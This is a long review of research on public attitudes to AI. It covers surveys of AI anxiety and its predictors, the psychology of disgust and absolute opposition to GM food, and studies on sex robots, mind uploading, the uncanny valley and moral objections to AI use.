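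A different problem with shorter scales is that they can mix feelings with predictions. The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, measures fear with three statements: that the respondent fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Only the first describes a feeling, so an economist who calmly expects large job losses would score higher on "fear" than an equally calm one who doesn't.

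A high score on any of these scales means that someone agrees with more anxious statements than most people do. It isn't a diagnosis, and it doesn't show that the person feels anxious on an ordinary day. There is also little evidence on how scores vary across whole populations. Alsudays reviewed 30 studies of employees, with 11,638 participants in all. Most came from China and Türkiye, often from hospitals and other health care settings. The studies mostly examined general AI anxiety rather than specific fears, so they provide little evidence on whether, say, fear of replacement and fear of losing control have different effects.

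### What predicts fear

People who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. In Clearer Thinking's study, all 16 concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. A correlation of that size means that one concern, such as scams, accounts for nearly a quarter of the variation in another, such as superintelligence. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation across all 16. Some of this may come from the survey format, since some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question. But it also suggests that many people have a general unease about AI, which they express about whatever danger the pollster mentions.

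Twelve personal traits, including age, income and religiosity, together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern about AI. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. People's own rating of how much they knew about AI made no difference.

EIG's survey of workers had similar results, but also linked views of AI to workers' other beliefs and whether they used AI. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. Workers who thought that good jobs were hard to find, that America no longer valued hard work, or that their own career was unsatisfying were 18 to 26 points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs. Age and education made no statistically detectable difference, but low earners, service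 workers and people in rural areas were more worried.

To compare these influences, EIG used Shapley decomposition, which divides a statistical model's R² among its variables. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for. The analyst adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R² when it enters. Suppose use of AI alone gives an R² of 0.10, beliefs alone give 0.12, and the two together give 0.18. Use adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.06 if it enters second, an average of 0.08. Beliefs add 0.12 or 0.08, an average of 0.10. Beliefs would then account for 56% of the explained variation and use for 44%, but the model would still leave 82% of the total variation unexplained.

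In EIG's results, beliefs accounted for 47% of what the model explains about views on jobs in general, use of AI for about 37% and personal characteristics for about 16%. The shares for workers' own careers were almost the same. Because the shares cover only what the model explains, they don't mean that beliefs account for nearly half of all anxiety about AI. One of the beliefs is also close to the view it predicts, since people who think good jobs are already hard to find are quite likely to think AI will make them harder to find.

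EIG suggests that using AI may reduce worry in the way exposure therapy does, by showing people its limits. But a one-time survey can't show whether use reduces worry or worried people avoid AI. A third factor such as income could also explain why users worry less: workers earning over $50,000 were among the most likely to use AI, and were less worried about it. Researchers disagree about the direction. Among the studies that Alsudays reviewed, one of Chinese technology workers treats AI use as a cause of anxiety about replacement, while several others treat anxiety as a cause of reluctance to adopt AI. An experiment could help settle this by giving AI tools to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users and comparing the two halves some months later.

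Existing polls give reason to doubt that using AI simply calms people's fears about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their job, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, yet white-collar workers were more likely to be concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete (32% against 22%). This may be because office work is more exposed to AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026.

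Politics may be becoming a stronger predictor of concern than either study suggests. Clearer Thinking found no link between ideology and overall concern in late 2025. Yet YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). On a related question, Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, but by August 2026 the figures had reversed to 44% and 56%. One plausible reason is that President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down. If party loyalty is behind the change, some people's answers about extinction may reflect whom they trust more than how afraid they are.

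### Is it fear?

Few of these surveys asked people whether they were afraid. The King's College London survey did record fear, which was less common than concern about AI's economic effects. About 70% of the British public were worried about AI's economic impact and 57% expected widespread unemployment, but 41% were afraid of AI. So at least about 29% were worried without being afraid, and at least 16% expected widespread unemployment without being afraid.

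News reports often blur the difference between seeing a risk from AI and fearing it. Landymore's headline called most Americans "terrified", based on a question about whether there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the same poll more accurately by using the verb "see". Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that growing majorities "fear" AI will take away their jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll it covered, a majority predicted fewer jobs for people in general, but 69% of workers were not concerned, or not so concerned, about their own jobs.

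Questions about likelihood are especially poor evidence of fear. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% thought this outcome somewhat or very likely, while 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% must have expected both. The question also set no date, so people who expected the end within a year and people who expected it in 500 years could give the same answer. Even the 17% in Politico's poll who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity are not necessarily the most afraid, because fear is a response to uncertain harm, and people who see no way out may feel something closer to resignation.

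Ortutay and Sanders interviewed people whose worries about AI involve different emotions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and says there is nothing he can do to control AI. He expects harm and sees no way to prevent it, a judgement that normally produces fear. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare her lessons, is frustrated that the president lets AI companies "do whatever they want". She has someone to blame and thinks regulation would help, so she sounds more angry than afraid.

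The public's demands about AI fit fear better than outright rejection. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Like fear, these demands depend on how dangerous AI is, although a calm person could make them too. If fear is behind them, evidence that AI is safe should reduce it, but probably not when the evidence comes from AI companies, because 45% of Americans don't trust the companies' leaders at all and another 29% don't trust them much.

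Avoidance is a less certain sign of fear. In the King's survey, 48% of Britons would rather avoid AI, but only 41% were afraid of it. At least 7% therefore want to avoid it for some other reason, such as distrust, lack of interest or distaste.

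## Disgust and opposition to new technology

Some people avoid AI without fearing it, and distaste may be one reason. Psychologists have studied this possibility most closely for genetically modified (GM) food, which many people oppose even though scientific bodies consider it as safe as conventional food. Researchers first claimed that disgust lies behind much of this opposition, then disagreed about what people mean when they call something disgusting.

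### Absolute opposition to modified food

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans online in the summer of 2013 for *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. Their initial sample of 1,022 people matched the US population in age, gender and income, and they kept the 859 who passed two attention checks.

Scott and colleagues classed people as absolutists if they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals and wanted it prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". After excluding 56 people who gave contradictory answers, they found that 64% of the rest were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolutists. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later classed an even larger share of opponents in Europe as insensitive to consequences, at 93% in France and 87% in Germany.

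The 2013 survey measured disgust in two ways. First, people imagined somebody eating a modified food, such as a tomato with added genes to keep it fresh, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Second, everyone completed the Disgust Scale–Revised, a 25-item questionnaire about how strongly a person reacts to unpleasant things in general. Absolutists also scored higher than other opponents on this questionnaire, but the difference was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

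People may report disgust at anything they strongly oppose, so Scott and colleagues also asked about a fishing method that kills dolphins. Absolute opponents of that method differed from milder opponents in anger, but not reliably in disgust. For GM food, the two groups differed in disgust but not reliably in anger. This is the best evidence in the survey that disgust has some particular connection with GM food.

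Disgust appears to predict opposition to GM food much less strongly than perceived risk does. When Scott and colleagues used both to predict support for legal restrictions, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk scored 0.55 standard deviations higher in support, compared with 0.12 for felt disgust. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data in *No Absolutism Here* and found that, among absolutists, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgement as disgust did. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected the reanalysis, calling the objections "theoretically and statistically faulty" in the title of their reply.

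Scott and colleagues argue that disgust at a food may lead people to judge it riskier, in which case adjusting for perceived risk hides part of disgust's effect. That is plausible, since most people know little about genetic engineering and have to judge it by something else. But people may also feel disgusted because they think the food is toxic, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

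Scott and colleagues also tested persuasion in a pilot study of 355 people. Some read ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and help to end hunger, before answering the questions about absolute opposition. Others answered the questions first. Absolutists made up 29% of those who had read the arguments and 35% of those who hadn't, a difference small enough to be chance. But if the split was roughly even, each group had fewer than 200 people, so the pilot could easily have missed a real fall of several percentage points. It is therefore weak evidence that absolutists never change their minds.

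### What people mean by "disgusting"

Scott and colleagues measured disgust and anger but not fear, so frightened people had no way to report their fear. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) argued in *What lies beneath* that many of them had probably used "disgust" instead. The researchers define disgust in the strict sense as a rejection of food, with nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. In ordinary speech, people also use the word for things they find irritating, creepy or wrong.

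They tested the argument in a single study of students at the University of Pennsylvania, 130 of whom completed it. The students rated seven unpleasant situations in two rounds, three weeks apart. The situations came from a standard questionnaire about disgust at sources of infection, and included stepping on dog mess, seeing a cockroach and sitting beside somebody with red sores. In one round, students rated how disgusting each situation was, and in the other, how much it produced each of twelve more specific reactions. The order of the rounds varied. Three weeks after the second round, in what looked like an unrelated survey of political attitudes, they said how much they agreed with restricting GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research whatever the benefits and risks. In the earlier research, people had answered everything in one sitting of about 15 minutes, which made it easier to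 guess the hypothesis and give matching answers.

| Reaction to the seven situations | Correlation with absolute opposition to GM food | Correlation with absolute opposition to all three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rated them "disgusting" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Felt creeped out | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Skin crawled, or wanted to shake something off | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Felt nauseated, gagged or lost appetite | 0.03 | −0.01 |
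| Wanted to run away | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disapproved of someone | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The first row confirms the original finding with a different questionnaire and different people, though the ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in opposition. The fourth row counts against disgust as the explanation, because students who felt sick at cockroaches and sores were no more likely than others to oppose modified food. The sample was small, but the gap between the correlations of 0.25 and 0.03 is wider than chance would usually produce. Students who called the situations "disgusting" were also slightly more opposed to nuclear power, which has nothing to do with eating.

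Royzman and colleagues concluded that opposition comes from a kind of fear. They took "creeped out" to mean unease about a threat that may or may not be real, and checked this with 42 of the students. Over 80% agreed that it meant feeling nervous or uneasy, and a similar share linked it to a possible threat. If that is right, explaining how genetic engineering works may reassure people more than safety statistics, because it would make the technology seem less strange. The researchers recommend trying such explanations.

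However, the table doesn't fit fear very well. Wanting to run away is the most recognisable sign of fear on the list, but it had no relation to opposition. This doesn't refute Royzman and colleagues' case, because they distinguish possible danger from definite danger, and people don't usually run from a mere possibility. But in their data, feeling creeped out correlated more strongly with crawling skin (0.69) than with wanting to run (0.61) or nausea (0.59). The students may have been reporting something closer to the shudder people feel at insects and parasites, which isn't clearly either fear or disgust.

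### The original authors answer

Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, made a similar objection. They pointed out that the students had explained "creeped out" as a phrase on its own and might have meant something else by it when they rated sores and cockroaches. Earlier research had found that people's feeling about such things differs from fear. Inbar and Scott also rejected the narrow definition of disgust. Only one of the seven situations involved food (mould on leftovers), and most theorists now regard disgust as a defence against infection by any route, including the skin. On that view, a person who shrinks from a stranger's sores without feeling sick is still disgusted.

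They supported this with data from 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France, who read about somebody eating a modified apple and modified salmon. Asked to pick the face that matched their reaction, 23% chose a disgusted face for the apple and 19% a frightened one. For the salmon, the figures were 31% and 20%. When the same people rated their feelings from 1 to 9, disgust scored higher than fear by a quarter of a point for the apple and half a point for the salmon. These differences are small for an emotion that is said to explain the opposition.

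The critics' reply suggests that both sides' figures depend heavily on which answers people could choose from. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) divided 922 people into three groups and used a different method in each to ask for their reactions to genetically engineering plants and animals for food.

| How people could answer | Disgust among everyone | Disgust among absolutist opponents |
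|---|---|---|
| Choose "angry" or "disgusted" | 62% | 73% |
| Choose one of twelve feelings, including "grossed out" | 3% | 7% |
| Write freely about thoughts and experience | 2% | 4% |

Even among people who did not oppose modified food, 54% picked "disgusted" when the only alternative was "angry". They presumably felt neither, so the question does not measure disgust.

The low figures are also biased, because people in the second group could pick only one feeling. Someone who was mainly worried and a little disgusted would have counted as worried. "Grossed out" is also a narrower and more childish term than "disgusted". So 3% is the share for whom disgust came first, and the share who felt any disgust must be at least as large.

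Plain fear was also uncommon. Of the absolutists who chose from twelve feelings, 2% said they were afraid and 6% creeped out, while 27% were suspicious, 22% worried and 16% bothered. Cusimano and colleagues count worry and suspicion as relatives of fear. That is reasonable for worry, but suspicion may have more to do with distrust of companies and scientists. Cusimano and colleagues also say they never claimed fear was people's main response to GM food, only that people who are quick to sense a threat are more likely to oppose it.

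In the group that wrote freely, only 14% mentioned any emotion. Of the absolutists in that group, 60% wrote only about harm and risk, although they had just told the researchers that they would ban the technology however small the risks were. This supports the view in *No Absolutism Here* that such absolutism is "empty", a response to a hypothetical question. People who are sure that a food is dangerous may agree to ban it "no matter how minor the risks" without really imagining that the risks are minor.

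Nobody in this dispute has shown that disgust causes opposition to GM food. Royzman and colleagues cite a review of more than fifty studies in which experimenters made people feel disgusted and then asked for moral judgements. Disgust had a tiny effect on the judgements, which vanished once the reviewers allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This is evidence against the idea that disgust from any source makes people more condemning, but it is weaker evidence about disgust at the technology itself, which those experiments did not set out to produce.

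### Sex robots and uploaded minds

Robots are not food, so any disgust at them would have to come from another source. Sex robots are a promising case for studying this disgust because they involve close bodily contact with a machine that strangers may have used.

For *Moral psychology of sex robots*, Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues recruited 172 visitors to Helsinki libraries for a pilot and 260 for the main experiment. Participants read a story set in 2035 about someone on a work trip who pays for an hour in a brothel. The researchers randomly varied whether the customer was married or single and whether the brothel offered humans or robots that customers couldn't tell from humans. Participants then rated how wrong the visit was. They condemned the robot's customers less than the human sex worker's, which would be surprising if a machine made the act more disgusting.

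In the main experiment, readers also completed a questionnaire on three kinds of disgust: pathogen disgust (at sources of infection), sexual disgust (at sexual behaviour) and moral disgust (at wrongdoing such as shoplifting). Pathogen disgust had no detectable relation to condemnation of the robots' customers, and was related only to condemnation of married customers of human sex workers. Koverola and colleagues suggest that people associate paid sex with disease and robots with cleanliness, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain the difference between married and single customers. They looked at many combinations without a hypothesis in advance, so the result for married customers may be due to chance.

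The absence of pathogen disgust is informative but not conclusive. In the example story that Koverola and colleagues printed, the customer first checks that the brothel has "impeccable hygienic standards". That detail may have removed the worry that the questionnaire could have detected.

Each extra point on the seven-point sexual disgust scale, whose items include hearing strangers have sex, predicted about half a point more condemnation of the brothel customer's actions. This held for both robot and human staff, so the staff being machines seems to make little difference to the link between disgust and condemnation.

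Koverola and colleagues asked about several emotions. In the pilot, readers agreed more that the visit was disgusting (an average of 3.1 out of 7) than that it made them angry (2.4) or afraid (2.3), but they agreed just as much that it made them sad. These averages are all below the midpoint of the scale and combine the robot and human versions of the story. The researchers then merged the answers into a single score for condemnation, so the main results can't separate disgust at the robot from sadness about the customer.

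Sexual disgust is also linked to disapproval of technology that doesn't involve sex. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people about a fictional scientist who copies his mind into a computer. He injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one, until his body drops to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. People more prone to sexual disgust condemned him more, as did people who valued purity.

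Fear of infection again seemed irrelevant, since people in the pilot who worried about germs or thought they caught illnesses easily did not judge the scientist more harshly, even though the story involved an injection. In the next study, 160 Finns read that the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and their judgments did not detectably differ between versions. With about 40 readers per version, the study could have detected only a large difference. But if people were recoiling from unnatural mixtures, the chimpanzee version might have been expected to produce one.

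The researchers do not know why people more prone to sexual disgust are more likely to reject mind uploading. Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that the group had repeated the result "over and over again" but could not explain it. Perhaps the questionnaire measures attachment to traditional rules about the body as well as disgust, which would lead people to reject both casual sex and mind uploading.

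Unexpectedly, people who were more anxious about death were more accepting of mind uploading, presumably because it offers a way to avoid it. So frightened people do not always oppose a strange technology, and may welcome one that they think could remove the danger.

Familiarity predicted attitudes more consistently than either emotion did. Science fiction fans were more accepting of mind uploading, and in the brothel studies they tended to be more accepting of sex robots. Enjoying science fiction may make such ideas seem less strange, or the same people may be drawn to both. This resembles the GM findings, in which a feeling of strangeness predicted opposition better than queasiness did.

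### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect resemblance makes people uneasy. He called this dip in liking the *uncanny valley*. AI-generated faces, voices and videos can now cause the same unease.

One hypothesis is that almost-human figures unsettle us because they look ill. Waxy skin, a fixed stare and jerky movements can be signs of disease in a person, and we may react to them in a machine even though it can't infect us. The reaction would then be a form of disgust, strongest for the most humanlike figures because creatures that resemble us are the most likely to carry diseases we can catch. A rival explanation is that people are uneasy when they can't tell what kind of thing they are looking at. People who are easily disgusted should react most strongly if the first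 explanation is correct, and people who dislike the unfamiliar should if the second is.

One indirect test used pictures of food. According to GovTech's *Why Do AI-Generated Images of Food Make People Uneasy*, 95 people rated how eerie, warm and realistic 38 AI-generated images were. Some images were realistic, some slightly wrong, some plainly unrealistic, and some showed rotten food. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025) reports that the slightly wrong pictures were the most unsettling. People reluctant to try new foods found them especially unsettling, but how easily people were disgusted by food made no significant difference.

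This result favours strangeness over contamination as the explanation, even though the test involved food, and spoiled food is one of the most common causes of disgust. But responses to a picture of a pizza may not apply to humanlike robots, and 95 people is too few to rule out a modest effect of disgust.

The uncanny valley is poor support for the idea that no improvement in the technology would remove people's revulsion, because the effect fades as pictures become fully realistic. People found realistic pictures of food more pleasant than nearly realistic ones, so an unsettling picture may only need to be more realistic.

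### Looking for disgust at AI itself

Few studies seem to directly measure disgust at AI-made text, images or companions, and the closest recent experiments concentrate on other reactions. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) examines negative emotions, anxiety and a sense of threat in response to AI-generated video, which have more to do with fear. *Minds Versus Codes* (Shitova and Wagner, 2026) compares people's laboratory responses to AI-generated and human-made advertisements, with an emphasis on attention, emotional engagement and trust.

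An aversion to AI can resemble disgust but have another explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The belief alone lowered the ratings, so better prose would not necessarily remove the penalty. Even a little help from AI was enough, much as a cockroach's brief touch is enough to put people off a glass of juice. The researchers, however, attributed the effect to authenticity. People liked the writing less because they thought it was less genuine, a judgment that doesn't require disgust.

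Questionnaires alone are unlikely to settle whether disgust contributes to dislike of AI. Choi, Soroka and Ploger (2025) studied disgust and the perceived risks of climate change in *The implications of self-reported and physiologically measured disgust sensitivity*. People who described themselves as easily disgusted saw more risk, but the link was far weaker when the researchers measured disgust from bodily responses. Some people may just express all their reactions more strongly, which could also produce a link between self-reported disgust and dislike of AI.

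A convincing demonstration would therefore need evidence other than people's use of the word "disgusted". Sensors on the skin can detect the small muscle movements that wrinkle the nose and raise the upper lip, even when an observer would see nothing. Cusimano and colleagues warn that a raised lip also appears in anger and contempt, so researchers would do better to look for the open-mouthed gape of somebody about to be sick. Researchers could also measure other physical responses, but sweating is not enough by itself, because it increases with fear and excitement too. Nausea and loss of appetite are more specific, although a researcher who accepts the broader definition of disgust would also want to know whether people avoid touching the thing.

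A test for contamination would best distinguish disgust from fear and anger, which don't normally spread by contact. Suppose people receive a handwritten letter of condolence and learn that the friend who sent it took one sentence from an AI system. The researchers could record whether people want to keep the letter, whether they will put it with other letters from that friend, and whether it helps if the friend crosses the sentence out. If people are disgusted, one sentence should be almost as bad as a whole page of AI text, and removing it shouldn't restore the letter.

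The same people would need to rate their fear and anger on separate scales, with an option for feeling nothing, and complete any questionnaire about general disgust some weeks earlier. Disgust would have to predict their behaviour even after controlling for fear and anger. The researchers should tell another group that the friend hired a professional writer to write the sentence. If this group wants to get rid of the letter just as much, they object to the friend using someone else's words rather than to the use of a machine.

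## Moral objections to AI that benefits do not remove

Some people reject a useful technology because they think using it is wrong, whether or not it disgusts them. Yoel Inbar, one of the psychologists who looked for such people among opponents of GM food, later helped look for them among opponents of AI. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello led that work at the University of Toronto, and the resulting paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, has grown from two studies to four.

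### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in coverage of AI as in coverage of GM food and vaccines. In another version of the paper, they add that moral language in AI coverage surged after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E, an image generator. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

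Journalists write headlines, so headlines are evidence of how the media discuss AI and only indirect evidence of what the public thinks. A headline about a student who cheated with ChatGPT contains moral language but no objection to AI.

The next three studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI outright, depending on the use, so no use faced majority opposition. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, stresses this in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, whose doctorate he supervised. Inzlicht writes that people who moralize AI are a minority "despite how loud they are".

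Most of the people who opposed AI said benefits would not change their view. Most also showed *quantity insensitivity*, meaning they thought a little AI use was as bad as a lot, and *universalism*, meaning they thought it was wrong for everyone. Someone with both attitudes would object to a single AI-generated picture in a book as much as to fifty, and would object even in a country where nobody else minded.

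If most opponents, meaning more than half, were absolutists for every use, absolutists would make up over 3% of the public for the least opposed use and over 22% for the most opposed. In the 2013 survey on GM food, absolutists were about 45% of the sample. They could not have reached that level for any use of AI, even if every opponent was an absolutist. Absolutists also may not be a majority of opponents for every use. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, apparently chatbots.

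People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues examined this pattern with structural equation modelling, a way to test how well proposed hidden causes reproduce the correlations between people's answers. A single factor, a general tendency to moralize AI, fit the answers best. The researchers think this means people have a general moral feeling about AI and are not weighing the risks and benefits of each use.

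The statistics don't settle that. Clearer Thinking's survey, which asked mostly about practical concerns such as scams and job losses, also found a single factor behind much of the variation in people's answers. Distrust of AI companies could produce the same pattern, since it would make a person wary of all their products. The single factor also describes only which people object. Objections also depend heavily on what the AI is for, as the gap between 6% and 44% shows.

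Moralizers typically gave practical reasons for opposing AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues think a moral sentiment lies behind these reasons. Absolute opponents of GM food also wrote mostly about harm and risk, but Cusimano and colleagues concluded that their absolutism was not real. The two teams drew opposite conclusions from much the same finding because the first trusted people's tick-box answers and the second trusted their written explanations.

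The fourth study links the tick-box answers to behaviour. Participants from two of the surveys came back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which they could use AI and stood to gain by doing so. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization in the earlier survey used AI 42% less. Since the gap was as long as a year and a half, the scores probably reflect more than a passing mood.

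It is less clear that morality held them back. People who moralize AI may also think that it grades badly, or have had less practice with it, and either would make them use it less. Researchers could learn more by varying the reward. Someone who refuses to use AI for ten cents but agrees for ten dollars is weighing benefits. Even someone who refuses the ten dollars might not be an absolutist, because people can turn down money for themselves and still want doctors to use AI if it saves lives.

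### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) studied why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. They listed 100 uses, half in personal life and half in organisations. Twenty concerned how people treat AI systems, such as whether they are polite to them. Each of 589 Americans was given 12 of the uses. For each use, they ticked whichever of five descriptions applied and rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the most and least acceptable uses and some in between.

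| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Giving an AI system false training data to bias its results | 1.50 | 57% | 45% | 95% | 34% | 40% |
| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
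| Letting AI judge small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Letting AI drive a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| Relying on AI to manage personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% | 38% |
| Using AI for daily office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% | 8% | 34% |
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

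Perceived risk alone is a poor predictor of what people will accept. Far more people thought a driverless car was risky than thought the same of a romance with a robot, yet they found the car much more acceptable. Almost everyone found the romance unnatural. Crash statistics could address worries about the car's safety, but no comparable data would answer that objection to the romance.

Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses. To get that figure, Eriksson and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 99 uses, predicted the hundredth, and repeated this until they had left out each use once. Practical judgements of risk and benefit alone predicted most of the variation (69.6%), and the other three qualities added about 22 percentage points.

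The model also gives a rough idea of how far benefits might outweigh a sense that something is wrong. For the 40 uses in personal life that did not concern the treatment of AI, it is:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

The equation measures each quality as the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For the robot romance, it predicts 1.91, close to the actual 1.89. If nobody thought the romance risky, the prediction would rise only to 2.34, far below the neutral point of 4. If everybody thought it beneficial, the prediction would be 4.33, even with 97% still calling it unnatural.

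That is an extrapolation from differences between uses, and convincing people of a benefit might not have the same effect. Convincing them might also be very hard, because people tended to see little benefit in the uses they found unnatural. For uses by organisations, perceived benefit had no statistically reliable effect once the model accounted for the other qualities. Unnaturalness and dishonesty had the largest effects for those uses, so benefits may do less to win support for an AI judge than for an AI companion.

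The figure of 91.4% describes average ratings, which conceal differences between people. Differences between uses accounted for only 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and much of the rest came from differences between people. The same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability of each use, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" and "dishonest" to match. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation between uses, which is still substantial.

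People who had experience with a particular use of AI tended to find it more acceptable and less unnatural. A single survey can't show that experience caused this difference, but if it did, some moral objections may weaken as AI becomes familiar.

### Does "nothing would change my mind" mean a gut feeling?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues reason from what opponents say to where their opposition comes from. Their argument has three premises:

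1. Most opponents of AI say that benefits would not change their minds.
2. People who say this hold a moral conviction about AI.
3. Moral convictions rest on feeling more than on reasoning.

If all three are true, evidence that AI is useful will not win over most opponents, because their opposition never depended on AI being useless. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that resistance stems from moral intuitions, which guide later reasoning. In the latest version, they say more cautiously that resistance is "partly moral in nature".

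#### Do opponents accept the hypothetical?

Opponents who say they would object to AI even if it were safe and beneficial may not really be imagining such an AI. The same doubt applies to the GM food surveys. Researchers could check by telling people to suppose that AI lawyers are safe, then asking how many mistakes they had imagined one making.

Who benefits from AI also matters. In the announcement of Heterodox Academy's online talk *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*, Inzlicht argues that people resist AI even after seeing that it works, and in uses as different as art and medical advice. "Pragmatic worry cannot explain that pattern," he writes. But fear of losing work could explain why people resist AI that works well, and distrust of AI companies could explain why they resist it in such different uses.

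The wording of the question may affect how many absolutists a survey finds. *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems. Half considered five jobs that AI might take over, and the other half five uses in personal health. An AI primary school teacher was the least popular of the jobs, with 62% against. Everyone who rejected a system then had to complete a sentence saying it should be developed "if...".

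That wording encourages people to name a condition, while a statement such as "no matter how great the benefits" encourages them to reject any condition. Nobody seems to have tried both wordings on the same opponents of AI. If many of them endorsed the absolute statement and then wrote "if it made fewer mistakes than a person", their endorsement would be weak evidence of an absolute objection.

#### Is it a moral conviction?

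"Nothing would change my mind" can also be an emphatic way of saying no. A football fan may swear never to support a rival club, whatever happens, without thinking that supporting it is immoral. The questions about universalism help distinguish emphasis from moral objection, because the fan doesn't think everyone else should shun the club. But a respondent who wants to register strong dislike of AI may still agree with every strong statement. The grading task addresses this problem better, because participants gave something up by avoiding AI.

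A survey that counts only absolutists, who object regardless of consequences, as moral objectors would also miss people whose moral objections depend on results. A person may think that autonomous weapons are wrong because they will kill civilians, and drop the objection if the weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. *Morally Opposed?*, by Horowitz and a co-author, divides reactions to such weapons into four types according to how people combine effectiveness and morality. Two of the types are "moral outcome" and "moral instinct", so in this scheme a moral reaction can be about results. Survey experiments in two waves of a large American election study confirmed that moral concerns about the weapons persist and that people have different kinds of moral concern.

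#### Does it come from feeling?

The premise that moral convictions rest on feeling is the hardest to defend, because people who hold a considered principle can give the same answers. Suppose an illustrator objects to AI art because companies trained their systems on artists' work without asking. Better pictures would not remove the objection, so a survey about benefits would record the illustrator as immovable. But asking for permission and paying for the work might remove it.

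Objections based on dignity are similar. A defendant might want a human judge because a person who takes away someone's liberty should understand what that means and answer for the decision. More accurate verdicts would not remove this objection, but it is open to argument because it depends partly on beliefs about what AI can understand and who is responsible for its decisions.

Mun and colleagues divided people's explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, about what would happen, and rule-based reasoning, about whether the act was right in itself. Rule-based reasoning was common when people judged a use unacceptable. Some participants, for example, regarded empathy as essential to being human and thought that AI lacked it. But people may adopt a principle because it fits what they already feel, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suspect, and a written explanation doesn't show whether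 they did.

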